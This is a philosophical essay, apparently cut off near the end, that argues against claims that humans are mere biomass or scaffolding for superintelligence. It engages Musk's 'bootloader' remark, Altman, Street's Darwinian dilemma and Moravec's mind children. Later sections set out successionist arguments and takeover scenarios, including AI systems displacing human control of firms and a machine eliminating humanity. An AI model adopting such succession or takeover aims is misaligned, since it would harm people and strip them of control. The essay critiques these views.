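# The moral value of human lives and the claim that humans are biomass or scaffolding

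## What the claims say and what an answer must do

Debates about the moral value of human lives concern whether human beings matter for their own sake and, if so, why. Most moral codes assume that they do. Under these codes, killing a person is a grave wrong, and a surgeon may not kill one patient to supply organs for five others. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about why human beings matter. Some point to reason, some to the capacity to feel, and others to God or to the ties between humans.

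Two claims challenge all of these answers. The biomass claim is that humans are only living matter and so have no special moral worth. The scaffolding claim is that humans have worth only as a means to, or a stage before, something better. In recent versions, that something is a superintelligence, a machine mind that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. People often conflate the two claims. A reply to one may not answer the other, because the first concerns what humans are made of and the second concerns what they bring about.

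### What people have actually said

Few people have asserted either claim outright. The remarks that critics quote most are largely forecasts or cost comparisons, and their exact wording matters.

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was "increasingly probable". Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced the post beside another from the same day, in which Musk warned that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Arena's *The Silicon Man* describes a bootloader as a small program that runs when a computer starts and prepares it for the main system, after which its work is over. Musk was therefore making a prediction and also expressing a negative view of what he predicted. Quoting only the words "biological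 boot loader" misrepresents him as endorsing an outcome he feared.

Musk restated the idea on 2 April 2025, writing that it "increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He had dropped the words "hope" and "just" from his earlier version. The new sentence described humanity's place in a sequence and included a forecast, but he did not say in it what humans are worth. In the hostile newsletter *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act*, oligarchwatch took Musk to have all but declared that producing a superintelligence is the point of humanity. Arena's essayist, who warms to the idea, also inferred that building such a mind would be our primary purpose as a species. Both moved from a role to a purpose, a step Musk had not taken in that sentence.

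Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the same image in *The Merge*, an essay that The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* dates to 2017. He guessed that humans would either serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence "and then fade into an evolutionary tree branch" or work out how to merge with machines successfully. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and hoped for one team whose members all care about everyone's well-being. The bootloader role was therefore one of two outcomes he forecast, and he preferred the other. The Nation's essayist replies that uploaded minds would be so unlike biological humans that they would form a new species, so Altman's preferred outcome also ends in replacement. This is a serious objection about what would count as human survival, but it does not show that Altman thinks humans are worthless. In a post of 1 May 2026,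 he wrote that OpenAI wants tools to "augment and elevate people" and not entities that replace them.

Altman's comparison of a model with a child has drawn more anger. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* reports that he made it at an Indian Express event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in answer to a question about the energy that AI training consumes. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, citing twenty years of life and the food eaten in that time. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he then added the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, and said the fair comparison is the energy used per answer once both human and model have been trained. He thought AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

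These claims are all descriptive, and some are easy to check. For example, twenty years of food at 2,000 kilocalories a day comes to about 17 megawatt-hours. The columnist Sarah O'Connor objects that such comparisons invite people to see themselves as inferior substitutes for robots. Her objection to the metaphor is fair, because the word "train" treats childhood as a process for producing answers. But the resources needed to raise a child don't measure the child's worth.

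Only one of the well-known remarks openly ranks anything. At an investor event in Hong Kong on 19 May 2026, Bill Winters, chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, discussed a plan to cut about 7,800 back-office jobs by 2030. In the transcript he later posted, reproduced in Caproasia's *$57 Billion Standard Chartered Bank CEO Bill Winters Issues Apology* (2026), he denied that this was cost cutting and spoke of replacing "in some cases, lower value, human capital" with financial and investment capital. He apologised on 22 May for the upset, but Reuters' *StanChart CEO apologises for 'upset caused' by AI comments* (2026) noted that he did not retract the comments.

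"Human capital" is the economists' term for the skills and knowledge that make someone's labour productive, so Winters was evaluating what certain work contributes to a bank. Winters himself wrote, in a memo that Banking Dive saw, that lost roles reflect "changes in the work, not the value of our people". Halimah Yacob, a former president of Singapore, called the original remark "demeaning". The wording helps to explain why, because calling people low-value capital describes them rather than a role they could leave for a better one.

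The biomass claim has other sources. The physicist Stephen Hawking said on television in 1995 that "the human race is just a chemical scum on a moderate size planet", and the philosopher John Gray wrote in *Straw Dogs* that human life has no more meaning than that of slime mould. Tallis quotes both in *You Chemical Scum, You* and answers that such statements refute themselves, because real scum has no concept of scum. His reply shows that the description leaves out the fact that this matter thinks, but not that thinking gives anything moral worth. Hawking's word "just" can mean either that humans contain no further ingredient or that nothing further about them matters. His astronomy supports at most the first meaning.

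### The two arguments

Written out in full, the argument for the biomass claim runs as follows.

1. Human beings are organisms and consist wholly of matter that evolution has organised.
2. Matter has no special moral worth.
3. The worth of a thing's materials exhausts the worth of the thing.
4. Therefore human beings have no special moral worth.

The argument for the scaffolding claim has a similar shape.

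1. Humanity is bringing about minds better than human ones.
2. Bringing about those minds is humanity's role.
3. A thing's role exhausts its worth.
4. Therefore human beings have worth only as a means to those minds.

Both arguments are valid, meaning the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The third premise of each usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Together, the two unstated premises amount to the assumption that a thing's worth depends entirely on what it is made of or what role it plays.

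The assumption that a thing's materials settle its worth is hard to believe. A love letter and a parking fine can be made of the same paper and ink but differ in value. If pain is a process in nerve cells, it consists of ordinary chemistry, and it is still bad for whoever feels it. The assumption would also mean that dogs and whales have no worth either and that there is nothing wrong with setting fire to a cat, which most people who call humans "just animals" don't want to conclude. Many who use that phrase mean that humans matter in the way other sentient animals do, and that view gives no support to treating humans as disposable.

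The scaffolding argument has a weak point even before its unspoken premise, because it infers a role from an effect. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Arena's essayist relies on this notion of function when he compares humanity to a finch's beak, whose purpose is to crack nuts although nobody designed it. But natural selection kept such beaks because earlier finches cracked nuts with them, whereas machines that did not yet exist cannot be the reason it kept humans. The comparison therefore counts against him, since superintelligence may turn out to be humanity's largest effect without being its purpose.

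Even if humanity did have a purpose in the full sense, that purpose would not necessarily make human lives worthwhile. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people learning that aliens had bred them for food. The discovery would explain why humans exist and what they were made for, but hardly anyone would conclude that being eaten is what makes a human life worthwhile. Arena's essayist accepts the example and replies that an acceptable purpose must also be cosmic in scale, personally relevant and good. But if goodness is a separate requirement, having a purpose is not enough. Anyone who claims humans are scaffolding still has to show that the outcome is good and that the humans who led to it had no worth of their own.

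The biomass argument also undermines the scaffolding argument. A superintelligence would be made of matter too, mostly silicon. If what something is made of determines its worth, the superintelligence is as worthless as the humans who built it, and humans are not scaffolding for anything valuable. A defender of the scaffolding claim therefore has to name some feature that makes the superintelligence valuable for its own sake, perhaps consciousness or understanding. If humans have that feature too, they are more than a means. The defender can still answer that the machines would have far more of it, or that humans fall below some threshold, but either answer is a new moral premise that needs its own argument.

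### Why facts alone do not settle it

David Hume gave the classic warning about arguments of this kind in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morals would reason about what is the case and then, without saying so, switch to what ought to be. He observed that "ought" expresses a new relation, which needs an explanation because it is hard to see how anyone could deduce it from statements that do not contain it.

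A valid argument can only draw out what its premises already contain. The premises "humans evolved" and "humans consist of carbon compounds" imply a good deal about biology, but nothing about how to treat anyone unless another premise connects biology with treatment. The same goes for forecasts. If machines will probably displace humans, it does not follow that they should, just as a forecast of an epidemic does not imply that the epidemic would be good.

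Philosophers have looked for exceptions. Arthur Prior pointed out in 1960 that any statement P entails "P or Q", so the fact that the English drink tea entails that either they drink tea or some outrageous duty holds. The deduction is valid but gives nobody a reason to do anything. In a more substantial case from 1964, John Searle argued that a man who says "I promise to pay you five dollars" has promised, so he is under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Most critics reply that Searle's notion of promising already includes the rule that one should keep promises. Even if Searle is right, neither case shows how to infer from chemistry or evolutionary history that persons are worthless.

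Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" also applies to arguments that humans matter. It is a fact that humans reason, suffer and love one another, but a further premise must connect that fact with worth. Every account of why humans matter contains such a premise, so it is useful to compare the premises on each side. "Suffering is bad for the one who suffers" is much easier to accept than "nothing that consists of atoms can matter".

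### Three kinds of value

Talk of worth is ambiguous partly because "valuable in itself" can mean two things. Christine Korsgaard, in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), argued that philosophers had habitually treated intrinsic and instrumental value as opposites and so confused two separate contrasts. One is whether people value a thing as an end or as a means. The other is whether its value comes from the thing itself or from some source outside it.

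- **Instrumental value** is the value a thing has because of what it brings about. A bus ticket has it: once the bus has gone, the ticket is litter.
- **Final value** is the value a thing has for its own sake. A family may keep a grandmother's wedding ring in this way, with no thought of selling or wearing it.
- **Intrinsic value** is value that depends only on a thing's own nature. The pleasure of a warm bath is a common candidate, since what seems good about it is simply how it feels.

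The ring has final value but not intrinsic value. An exact copy would have the same gold and the same shape, but the family would not want it, because the ring's value depends on its history, which lies outside the metal. One of Korsgaard's examples is a beautifully enamelled frying pan, which people may choose partly for its own sake, but only given the role that frying pans play in human life. The pan's usefulness is a condition of its final value, so the two do not conflict.

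The scaffolding claim denies that humans have final value, meaning value for their own sake, so an answer needs to establish only that they do. It need not show that humans would still have worth if nothing else existed. An answer can also allow that human worth depends on a relation to God or to other people, because something can get its value from an outside source and still be valuable for its own sake.

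Humans can be useful and still matter for their own sake. A nurse is useful to the thirty patients on her ward, and the hospital would be right to describe her shift in terms of what it achieves. But she also matters for her own sake, which is why the hospital may not work her to collapse even if the patients would gain by it. Harming her would still be wrong after she retires and is no longer useful to the ward. Immanuel Kant's rule against treating persons *merely* as means allows people to make use of one another, but not to treat anyone as only a means. Humanity could likewise be a bootloader, in Musk's descriptive sense, and consist of eight billion people who each matter.

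### Moral status, dignity and grounds

A ring can have final value even though nobody can wrong it. When people ask about the value of humans, they usually want to know whether humans have moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines an entity with moral status as one that counts morally for its own sake, even if only a little. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take this to mean that the entity's interests must count toward that total. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the entity's sake that are prior to any such total and may conflict with it, and that anyone who ignores these reasons wrongs the entity.

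Some of these philosophers think moral status comes in degrees, the highest being full moral status. The core of full moral status is a very strong presumption against killing, experimenting on or otherwise interfering with the being that has it, even for the sake of art, justice or world peace. Many add a strong reason to aid the being, and some add a strong reason to treat it fairly. The presumption may give way in extreme cases, perhaps when a very large number of lives is at stake, but overriding it is still regrettable in some way.

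It matters for whose sake a reason holds. Someone might urge kindness to infants only because infants who are treated roughly grow into dangerous adults. That may be a good reason, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out about proposals of this type, it is a reason for the sake of other beings and gives the infant no moral status. Similarly, Musk suggested in 2024, in a remark quoted by oligarchwatch, that biological intelligence could serve as "a backstop" in case digital intelligence proved brittle. This reason to keep humans around would no longer hold once digital intelligence became reliable.

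Dignity is a narrower idea than moral status. It is a worth or standing that all persons hold equally and that nobody may trade against other goods. A mouse may have moral status without dignity, if its suffering counts but a large enough benefit to others can outweigh it. Dignity in this sense does not depend on composure or social rank, so someone who is confused, incontinent or in prison has as much of it as a judge. It is also a little stricter than full moral status, which on the usual account can be outweighed when enough lives are at stake.

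To ground worth is to say what makes a being matter, which is different from giving a cause or evidence. When a patient with a broken leg screams, the scream is evidence of pain, the fracture caused the pain, and the pain itself gives a doctor reason to help. Evolution is a cause, like the fracture. It explains how humans became able to think and suffer, but not whether thinking or suffering makes them matter.

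### The five tests

A ground that is to answer both claims has to do several things at once.

1. **Natural origin.** Does the ground hold if humans arose by evolution and consist of ordinary matter? This is fair because the biology behind the biomass claim is well established, and an answer that had to deny it would make human worth hostage to a losing argument.
2. **Usefulness.** Does it hold while humans serve as means to something else? This is fair because everyone is useful to someone, so a worth that usefulness cancelled would belong to nobody.
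3. **Being surpassed.** Does it hold if other minds come to exceed humans in the very quality that the ground names? This is fair because the forecast behind the scaffolding claim may come true, and because nobody thinks a person loses worth when a cleverer one enters the room.
4. **Coverage.** Does it include every human, among them newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities? This is fair because the thing to explain is the worth of human lives, and not only the lives of those able to argue about it.
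5. **Non-replaceability.** Does it explain why one cannot exchange a person for another of equal or greater value without moral loss? This is fair because the scaffolding claim amounts to a proposed exchange, and because a second child does not make good the death of the first.

The tests are hard to pass together. An account that bases human worth on high intelligence seems to set humans apart from other animals, but it leaves out infants and could rank machines above humans. Altman wrote in *The Merge* that human self-worth depends heavily on intelligence, and that an AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos "barely worth discussing". An account that requires only the capacity to feel includes infants, but also most of the animals that people eat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from its survey that no existing account has fully explained why infants and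 cognitively impaired humans have full moral status while most animals lack it.

Coverage and non-replaceability are moral demands, and an opponent can reject them. A strict utilitarian may say that persons are replaceable in principle, and that the feeling that they aren't is a useful habit that keeps people from killing one another. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it cannot object in principle to replacing humanity with minds that are better off, and can only argue about whether the new minds really would be better off.

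## The view that humans are organisms with no special worth

The better arguments for the biomass claim start from how humans came to exist and how they came to think that their lives matter. Few philosophers have based the claim on what humans are made of. The mildest of the better arguments denies that the human species has special moral status, while the more radical ones cast doubt on every belief about value.

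### Darwin and the supports of human dignity

In *Created from Animals* (1990), the American moral philosopher James Rachels attacked the traditional view that human life has a unique value, that animal life has comparatively little, and that the main purpose of morality is to protect human beings. He thought this view rested on the beliefs that God made humans in his own image and that only humans are rational. *Prospects for Human Dignity after Darwin* traces both beliefs through pagan and Christian thought, and contrasts them with Darwin's claims that humans and animals share ancestors and differ "by degree and not by kind".

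Rachels accepted that evolution does not logically refute human dignity, but he argued that it takes away the evidence for dignity. Suppose a woman believes that her violin is a Stradivarius because of its label and a dealer's certificate. If she learns that both are forgeries, the violin could still be genuine, but she has lost her reasons for thinking so. On Rachels's account, Darwin similarly undermined both supports of dignity. People had some reason to think that a designer had made humans with special care while living things seemed to need a designer, but natural selection explained the appearance of design without one. Shared ancestry then made it likely that other animals would have some degree of reason, and Darwin filled whole chapters of *The Descent of Man* (1871) with examples.

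A believer can reply that God worked through evolution, and critics complain that Rachels passed over some of the options open to such a believer. Rachels also thought that any other capacity proposed as the basis of dignity would fail as rationality does, because Darwinism predicts that animals will have some of it too. Dixon (2007), in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, answers this argument with Darwin's own account of conscience.

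Darwin described a mother bird that abandons her chicks because her urge to migrate is temporarily stronger than her urge to feed them. He thought she would feel an agony of remorse if she could later picture them dying of cold and hunger. On this account, a conscience comes from social instincts combined with enough memory and intelligence to look back, so one species could acquire it gradually while its relatives had none. Continuity between species therefore doesn't guarantee that animals share every morally important capacity. A defender of dignity would still have to explain why having a conscience makes a being matter morally, and what to say about newborns, who don't have one.

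### Moral individualism

Rachels replaced dignity with what he called moral individualism. On this view, how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to, and only characteristics relevant to the treatment count. A doctor may give one patient antibiotics and another a plaster cast because the first has an infection and the second has a broken arm. Their nationalities would not be a reason to treat them differently, and Rachels thought the same was true of an individual's species.

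On this view, humans and many animals have equal standing when it comes to pain. A rabbit's inability to do algebra doesn't affect how much a chemical hurts its eyes. If it is wrong to hurt a human in this way because of the pain, it is also wrong to hurt a rabbit that would feel the same pain. Killing is different because individuals differ in what they lose by it. Rachels distinguished being alive, which humans share with shrubs, from having a life, which includes memories, plans and attachments. A woman usually has much more of a life in the second sense than a mouse does, so killing her is usually much worse. Most people already believe this, but Rachels reaches the conclusion by considering the woman as an individual, without regard to her species.

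His version of Darwinism therefore lowers the rank of the human species without making individuals worthless. It is still wrong to harm a person, just as it is still wrong to rob a duke who lost his rank when his country abolished the nobility.

The view weakens the moral standing of the humans with the fewest capacities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* sets out the "argument from marginal cases", which holds that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities are no more rational than some animals, so anyone who denies moral status to animals because they lack reason must deny it to these humans as well. Philosophers who use the argument normally conclude that animals have moral status, but someone could equally conclude that these humans have none. Moral individualism rules out the harshest version of that conclusion, since infants plainly feel pain.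 But it gives them weaker protection against painless killing, because a newborn has barely begun to have a life in Rachels's sense. The obvious response is to say that being human matters in itself, which Rachels would have called speciesism.

Under moral individualism, a machine with the relevant characteristics would also have claims on the same footing as anyone else. If it had more to lose than any human, Rachels's reasoning about the woman and the mouse suggests that destroying it would be worse than killing the woman. She would still have as much to lose as she did before the machine was built, however, because her plans and attachments would be the same.

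### Error theory

Rachels accepted that there are moral truths and argued about whom they protect, but the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that there are any. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued for what philosophers call error theory. According to this theory, someone who says that torture is wrong means that it is wrong whatever anyone feels, and that everyone therefore has a reason not to do it. Mackie thought that the world contains no such facts, and that ordinary moral claims are therefore all false, like claims about witches, even though people make them sincerely and understand them.

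Mackie gave two main reasons for denying that there are objective values. The first is that societies disagree about morals, and he thought their ways of life explain the disagreement better than different degrees of insight do. For example, he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, more than the other way round. The second is that objective values would be very strange. Merely knowing about one would have to motivate a person to act, and people would need a special faculty to detect it. Mackie also asked what could connect the natural fact that someone causes pain for fun with the supposed further fact that the act is wrong.

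Error theory is the strongest form of the biomass claim because it doesn't rely on the doubtful inference from what humans are made of to what they are worth. If it is true, it is false that human lives matter, but it is also false that a universe full of brilliant machines would be better than one without them, or that humans ought to make way. Mackie did not conclude that people may do as they like. He thought people need a morality because their sympathy is limited and life goes badly when nothing corrects for that, and he spent much of the book describing one they could invent and maintain.

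Many philosophers are more confident that torturing a child for fun is wrong than they are of any theory about what sorts of facts can exist, so they see no reason to give up that belief for error theory. Mackie thought his opponents' best reply was to find "companions in guilt", other things that are just as strange as moral values but that nobody wants to give up. Reasons for belief are the obvious candidate. If there are no objective facts about what anyone has reason to do, there may also be none about what anyone has reason to believe, in which case nobody has an objective reason to believe error theory.

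### Street's Darwinian dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues more precisely for a less drastic conclusion. She argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value do not depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes, meaning their desires, approvals and judgements about what matters. According to a realist, Hitler was depraved whatever anyone thinks, now or after reflection. Street's argument has five steps.

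1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it was related to them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most human judgements about value are probably wrong, unless humans have been extraordinarily lucky.
4. If it was related to them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could grasp these truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
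5. Realism therefore cannot give a satisfactory account of how evolution shaped human values.

Street supports step 1 with patterns that hold across cultures. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures that saw danger as a reason to approach would have died early and left few descendants. Chimpanzees seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have groomed them or given them food, which suggests that such tendencies are older than language.

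In her account, selection shaped inclinations simpler than finished moral judgements, and these inclinations, along with culture and reasoning, influenced what people later came to judge. Her argument depends on this biology, which she presents as plausible speculation. In one of her examples, if humans had evolved like the social insects, they might have regarded their own survival as good only insofar as it was useful to the community. The claim that humans are scaffolding might then have seemed obvious to them.

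Step 3 is one horn of the dilemma. Street says that if evolution had no relation to the truth about value, relying on it is like setting out for Bermuda and letting wind and tide set the course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. A realist will object that careful reflection can steer the boat. Street replies that people can only test one judgement about value by relying on others. If evolution contaminated all of these judgements, it also contaminated the ones people use to sort the good from the bad.

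Step 4 is the other horn of the dilemma, where the realist may say that recognising truths about value helped human ancestors to survive, just as speed helped cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with another, the adaptive link account. On the adaptive link account, valuing things led creatures to respond to their circumstances in ways that left more descendants, whether or not anything they valued was really valuable. A parent who experiences a child's hunger as calling for action will feed the child, much as a reflex pulls a hand back from a hot surface.

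Street thinks the adaptive link account is easily the better explanation. It is simpler because it does not need independent truths about value. It also has a clear mechanism. A creature that fails to notice a fire gets burned, but failing to notice an independent truth about value has no such physical effect. The account also explains more, including the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Many people now reject that tendency, so a realist can hardly say that humans developed it because it is correct. Street explains the conviction that killing a human is much more serious than killing a plant or another animal in the same way, arguing that ancestors who felt this survived and reproduced more successfully.

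### How realists reply

In *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism*, David Enoch (2010) offers the realist a third option in Street's dilemma. Two things can go together without either causing the other, as umbrella sales and flooded cellars both rise when it rains. Enoch suggests that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good. Selection led creatures to value what helps them survive, so their values roughly match the truth about value, and the goodness of survival explains the match. The match need not be exact, because people who start out roughly right can improve their values through reflection. Street said reflection could not do this for people who start out mostly wrong.

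Street's defenders object to Enoch's premise that survival is good. Humans would believe it whether or not it was true, for the reasons Street gives, so her defenders say that Enoch assumes what he needs to prove. A realist can answer that nobody can check the reliability of the senses without using some of them, and that a standard that allows no starting assumptions would lead to doubt about everything. Enoch's explanation shows that someone who already trusts some of her values need not give them up when she learns about evolution, but it will not persuade someone who trusts none of them. It also supports less than a defender of human worth would want, since the survival of rats could be somewhat good in the same way.

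Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account. He argues that all three main objections to it are flawed, so step 4 fails and realism survives. The account is more plausible if facts about value are natural facts, such as facts about what injures or benefits a creature, because it is easy to see why noticing these would be an advantage. Street anticipates this move and replies that someone still has to determine which natural facts are the good ones, and can only do so with judgements that evolution has influenced.

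Pain is the realist's most promising example, and Street raises a separate dilemma about it. If pain is merely a sensation that somebody could in principle enjoy, it is hard to see why it must be bad for a person who does enjoy it. If a sensation counts as pain only when the creature that has it is inclined to avoid it, then its badness depends on an attitude, and realism about pain is false. But realists can accept the second description without much loss. Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, two of the best-known realists, held that pain's badness doesn't depend on anyone's *beliefs* about value, but they did not think it was independent of how pain feels to the sufferer. Street and her critics can agree that colic is bad for a baby, even though the baby has no beliefs about value.

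The argument may also undermine too much. Street grants that any good scientific explanation of what people value, Darwinian or not, would cause the same trouble for realism, provided it didn't mention independent truths about value. She adds in a note that she thinks the dilemma extends to reasons for belief. If so, a realist who accepts the argument should also doubt that simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory to another, although Street's case against the tracking account relies on simplicity. She can reply that we should reject only the realist's account of these reasons and keep the reasons themselves. Someone who uses evolution to discredit human worth cannot give that reply, because it preserves the reasons for valuing human lives as well as the reasons for believing biology.

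### Value that depends on valuers

Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. "Before life began, nothing was valuable," she writes. Then creatures began to value things, because those that valued certain things tended to survive. She illustrates this with a constructivist view, on which a person's reasons depend on what they would judge in "reflective equilibrium", that is, after testing their judgements against one another and against the facts. People can still be mistaken on this view. For example, a man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that opinion would not survive comparison with his other convictions.

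This kind of theory leaves much more room for human worth than its origins suggest, because it allows human lives the same kind of final value as the grandmother's ring. Evolution explains why parents care about a daughter for her own sake, but the explanation doesn't show that they are mistaken or give them a reason to stop, just as a man has no reason to stop loving music when he learns that he got that love from his father. Most people would still think that human beings matter after any amount of reflection, so for them the biomass claim is false.

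But on Street's theory, the view that humans have no special worth is false only for those who start from something like human attitudes. A machine with perfectly consistent attitudes that cared only about mathematical proofs would make no mistake, on this theory, if it eliminated humanity to make room for more computers. The humans who tried to stop it would not be mistaken either. Kantian constructivists hope to avoid this result by showing that anyone who values anything at all must value persons. If they fail, minds sufficiently unlike human ones have no reason to respect human worth, and only power can settle the dispute between the machine and its victims.

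### Why none of this favours machines

Ranking machines above humans requires a reason to assign less worth to humans that doesn't also apply to machines. The arguments for the biomass claim don't provide one.

The simplest argument for this view is that humans lack worth because they consist of matter. That would follow if worth required something immaterial. Value naturalists, as Street describes them, think it doesn't, because goodness may be identical with certain natural properties, just as water is identical with H2O. If they are right, the fact that humans are entirely natural doesn't settle whether they have worth. People who insist on the argument share an assumption with people who think that only an immortal soul could make a human being matter. They disagree about whether humans have something immaterial, but both assume that worth requires it, in which case a computer would need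 it too.

Arguments from origins don't apply only to human worth either. If an evolutionary explanation discredits people's attachment to human life, it should also discredit their admiration for intelligence, which evolution explains equally well. A machine's values would come from its training, and Street says that one could construct a similar dilemma for any sufficiently extensive causal influence on a being's values. If a superintelligence claimed that minds like its own mattered more than human ones, its training would explain the claim at least as well as any insight into value would, so the debunker would have to be equally suspicious of it.

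Error theory has the broadest implications, because on this view no outcome is better than any other. A universe full of art and discovery would be no better than an empty one. The size of the future does not change this, because if one conscious life is worth nothing, a thousand billion of them across the galaxy are also worth nothing.

This argument doesn't refute someone who really believes that nothing matters. He is consistent, but he can't give anyone else a reason to replace humanity, or to build anything. He may want machines to take over, but other people want to go on living, and on his own view his preference has no more authority than theirs.

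### Cosmic size and human skill

Hawking called humanity chemical scum on a moderate-sized planet. In *The Absurd* (1971), Thomas Nagel questioned whether being small or short-lived makes human life absurd. If nothing people do now will matter in a million years, he argued, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, including the fact that present actions will have stopped mattering. He also argued that if life is absurd because people are tiny and live for seventy years, it's hard to see how it would be less absurd if they filled the universe or lived for ever.

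Nagel also pointed out that chains of justification end within ordinary life. Taking aspirin for a headache or stopping a child from touching a hot stove is reasonable without any further, cosmic purpose. He still thought human life was absurd, but because people cannot help taking their lives seriously, yet can always step back and see whatever they take seriously as open to doubt. A vast artificial mind that could reflect on itself would be in the same position. Nagel's argument removes an objection to human worth but does not establish that humans have worth. It also makes the scaffolding claim less attractive, because spreading through space would not by itself give a successor the significance that humans supposedly lack.

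A more common way to diminish people now is to compare what they can do with what machines can do. Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to this in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio at a conference in September 2023 how a system with no capacity for conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't *we* more than that?" she asked. She agrees with Bengio that powerful, unreliable AI is dangerous and that governments urgently need to control it better, but she objects to the word "superhuman" because, in her view, it hides what people care about in being human.

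People who use the word "superhuman" can fairly reply that they are only describing performance. A crane has superhuman strength, and nobody thinks less of dockers for it. But Vallor worries that people will start to judge each other by their performance on tasks, which is a sensible way to judge a tool but not a daughter or a friend. The reaction to Altman's energy comparison showed how easily that can happen.

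Vallor also says that the AI systems of 2024 were "dark inside", with no feelings or experience at all, though some philosophers consider the question more open. Her objection to measuring people by their output holds whether or not she is right about this. Her list of what machines lack is a weaker account of why humans matter, because a later machine might have more empathy and better moral judgement than any human, and by that standard it would matter more.

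## The view that humans matter as a step towards better minds

The arguments for the biomass claim give machines no advantage over humans. Successionists, who hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, try to supply one. They give four different reasons, often in the same talk: that succession is inevitable, that the successors would have better lives, that they would have greater capacities, and that the universe is moving towards greater intelligence and humans should help it along.

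Machines replacing humanity can mean that they take over its decisions or that no humans are left. People might live comfortably under a machine government, so someone who welcomes one may still be appalled by human extinction.

### Moravec's mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the view its classic form in *Mind Children* (1988). He predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it, and told readers not to think of this as oblivion.

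Moravec starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. Culture includes skills, ideas and records, which people keep in their nervous systems, in libraries and increasingly in computers. It still needed people to maintain it and pass it on, but Moravec expected machines to do more of that work each year until they could repair, copy and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without human genes, and DNA would be "out of a job".

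Moravec thought this could save much of what people value in themselves. A woman's genes may survive in her children, but most of what she learned in seventy years dies with her. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989) describes Moravec's best-known proposal for avoiding this loss. A robot surgeon builds a computer model of a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the model. If nothing feels different, the surgeon removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. By the end the skull is empty, but the patient has never lost their train of thought. The successors Moravec imagined would therefore include former humans as well as new minds.

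Leithauser complained that Moravec took for granted that a mind is a kind of machine. Moravec suggested sending a robot messages of success and danger, which he called "pleasure" and "pain", and he soon used both words without quotation marks. But a danger message can stop a robot from walking off a ledge whether or not the robot feels pain. Moravec did believe he could see the beginnings of awareness in his robots' internal models of the world, and that this awareness would grow into humanlike consciousness.

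In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) recalled that *Mind Children* forecast humanlike performance from ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years, or around 2028. A machine could meet that deadline and feel nothing, so better performance would not show that he was right. He imagined a civilisation that would spread out from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind", but if its machines felt nothing, it would only be making more computers.

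### Succession as a forecast

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that four facts make succession inevitable.

1. No government or organisation can give humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
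3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton added that the successors might be AIs or AI-augmented humans, and that the outcome could be good or bad. Patel accepted all four claims but still wanted to influence what kind of succession it would be.

The first claim is weaker than it looks. Governments with deep disagreements have still agreed to ban chemical weapons, so a lack of consensus makes restraint difficult but not impossible. The fourth claim has more support. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and manufacture goods better than people can. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Competition could therefore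 end human control of commerce without anyone deciding to end it.

Ball doesn't consider this a positive vision. The mechanism he describes would work equally well if the machines were fast, ruthless and unconscious, so their gaining power would be poor evidence of their worth.

The forecast therefore needs no assumption about consciousness, but it also gives nobody a reason to welcome the outcome. In the talk abstract *The future of AI*, Sutton says that people can see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach and should therefore embrace it. His argument moves from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, which is the kind of reasoning Hume criticized.

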